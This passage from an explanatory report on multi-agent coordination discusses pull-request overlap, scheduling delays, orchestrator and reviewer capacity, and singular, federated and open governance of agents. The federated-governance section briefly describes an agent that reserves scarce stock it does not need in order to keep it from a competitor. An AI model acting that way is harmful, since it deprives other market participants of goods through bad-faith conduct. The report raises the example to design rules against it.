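Muku wrote the scopes by hand, and predicting them automatically is hard. Subramanian and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict if two pull requests would change the same file, using their descriptions, timing and similar data. Its predictions ranked a pair that overlapped above one that did not about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agents can also duplicate work in different files. Of nearly 7,000 pairs of pull requests with almost identical titles, 79.6% changed no file in common.

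The compiler project had hidden dependencies too. After the agents had fixed the files one by one, some pairs of files still failed together, although each file worked without the other. Dividing the work therefore still requires a causal model. Whoever divides it has to do much of the causal reasoning that the agents would otherwise do, and has to do it before the work starts.

Separating agents in time also makes them wait, as with the hand-offs in ParallACT. Subramanian and colleagues replayed the history of 97 projects and calculated how long the work would have taken under different schedules. Handling one pull request at a time removed all overlaps between files but made the typical project take 167% longer. A scheduler that knew in advance which pull requests would overlap could remove all the overlaps while making the work take 33% longer. A realistic scheduler, which had to predict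 the overlaps, removed about 92% of them and made the work take 65% longer. Many of these overlaps would have been harmless, so these results overstate the benefit of waiting.

An orchestrator can also cause delays. If it takes 2 minutes to check a result, it can check 30 an hour. Ten workers that each produce three results an hour keep it fully busy, and any more workers only lengthen the queue. But removing the orchestrator could increase errors, since teams with one had the lowest trace-level error factor in the study by Kim and colleagues. Human reviewers also have limited capacity. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and pausing less important agents when the queue exceeds it. They would let automatic rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse.

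### Agents from different organisations

So far we have assumed that someone can impose a lock or a schedule on every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance by how far this assumption holds.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. A company whose agents share a budget can use any of these devices, and if an agent ignores them, the company can change its instructions or shut it down.

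In federated governance, several organisations share an environment, such as an online marketplace, under rules they have agreed on. Each controls only its own agents. The marketplace's operator could run the locks and keep the record, but the participants may have conflicting interests. For example, a buyer's agent might reserve scarce stock it doesn't need, just to keep it from a competitor. The rules would have to limit how long a reservation lasts or charge for it. Participants may also refuse to declare what their agents plan to do, because a rival could use the information.

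In open environments, no authority covers all the agents, and an organisation may not know who runs the agent it is dealing with. Reid and colleagues say that agents in these environments should distrust each other by default and verify every interaction. Voluntary standards can help, but nobody can force an unknown party's agent to obey a lock.

A company can enter one of the last two tiers without noticing. If it builds a sales agent to talk to people and a customer sends an agent instead, the company is dealing with an agent it doesn't control. The company can't schedule that agent's work or inspect its instructions, but it can still run its own checks, such as having its payment system reject any order that exceeds the remaining budget.
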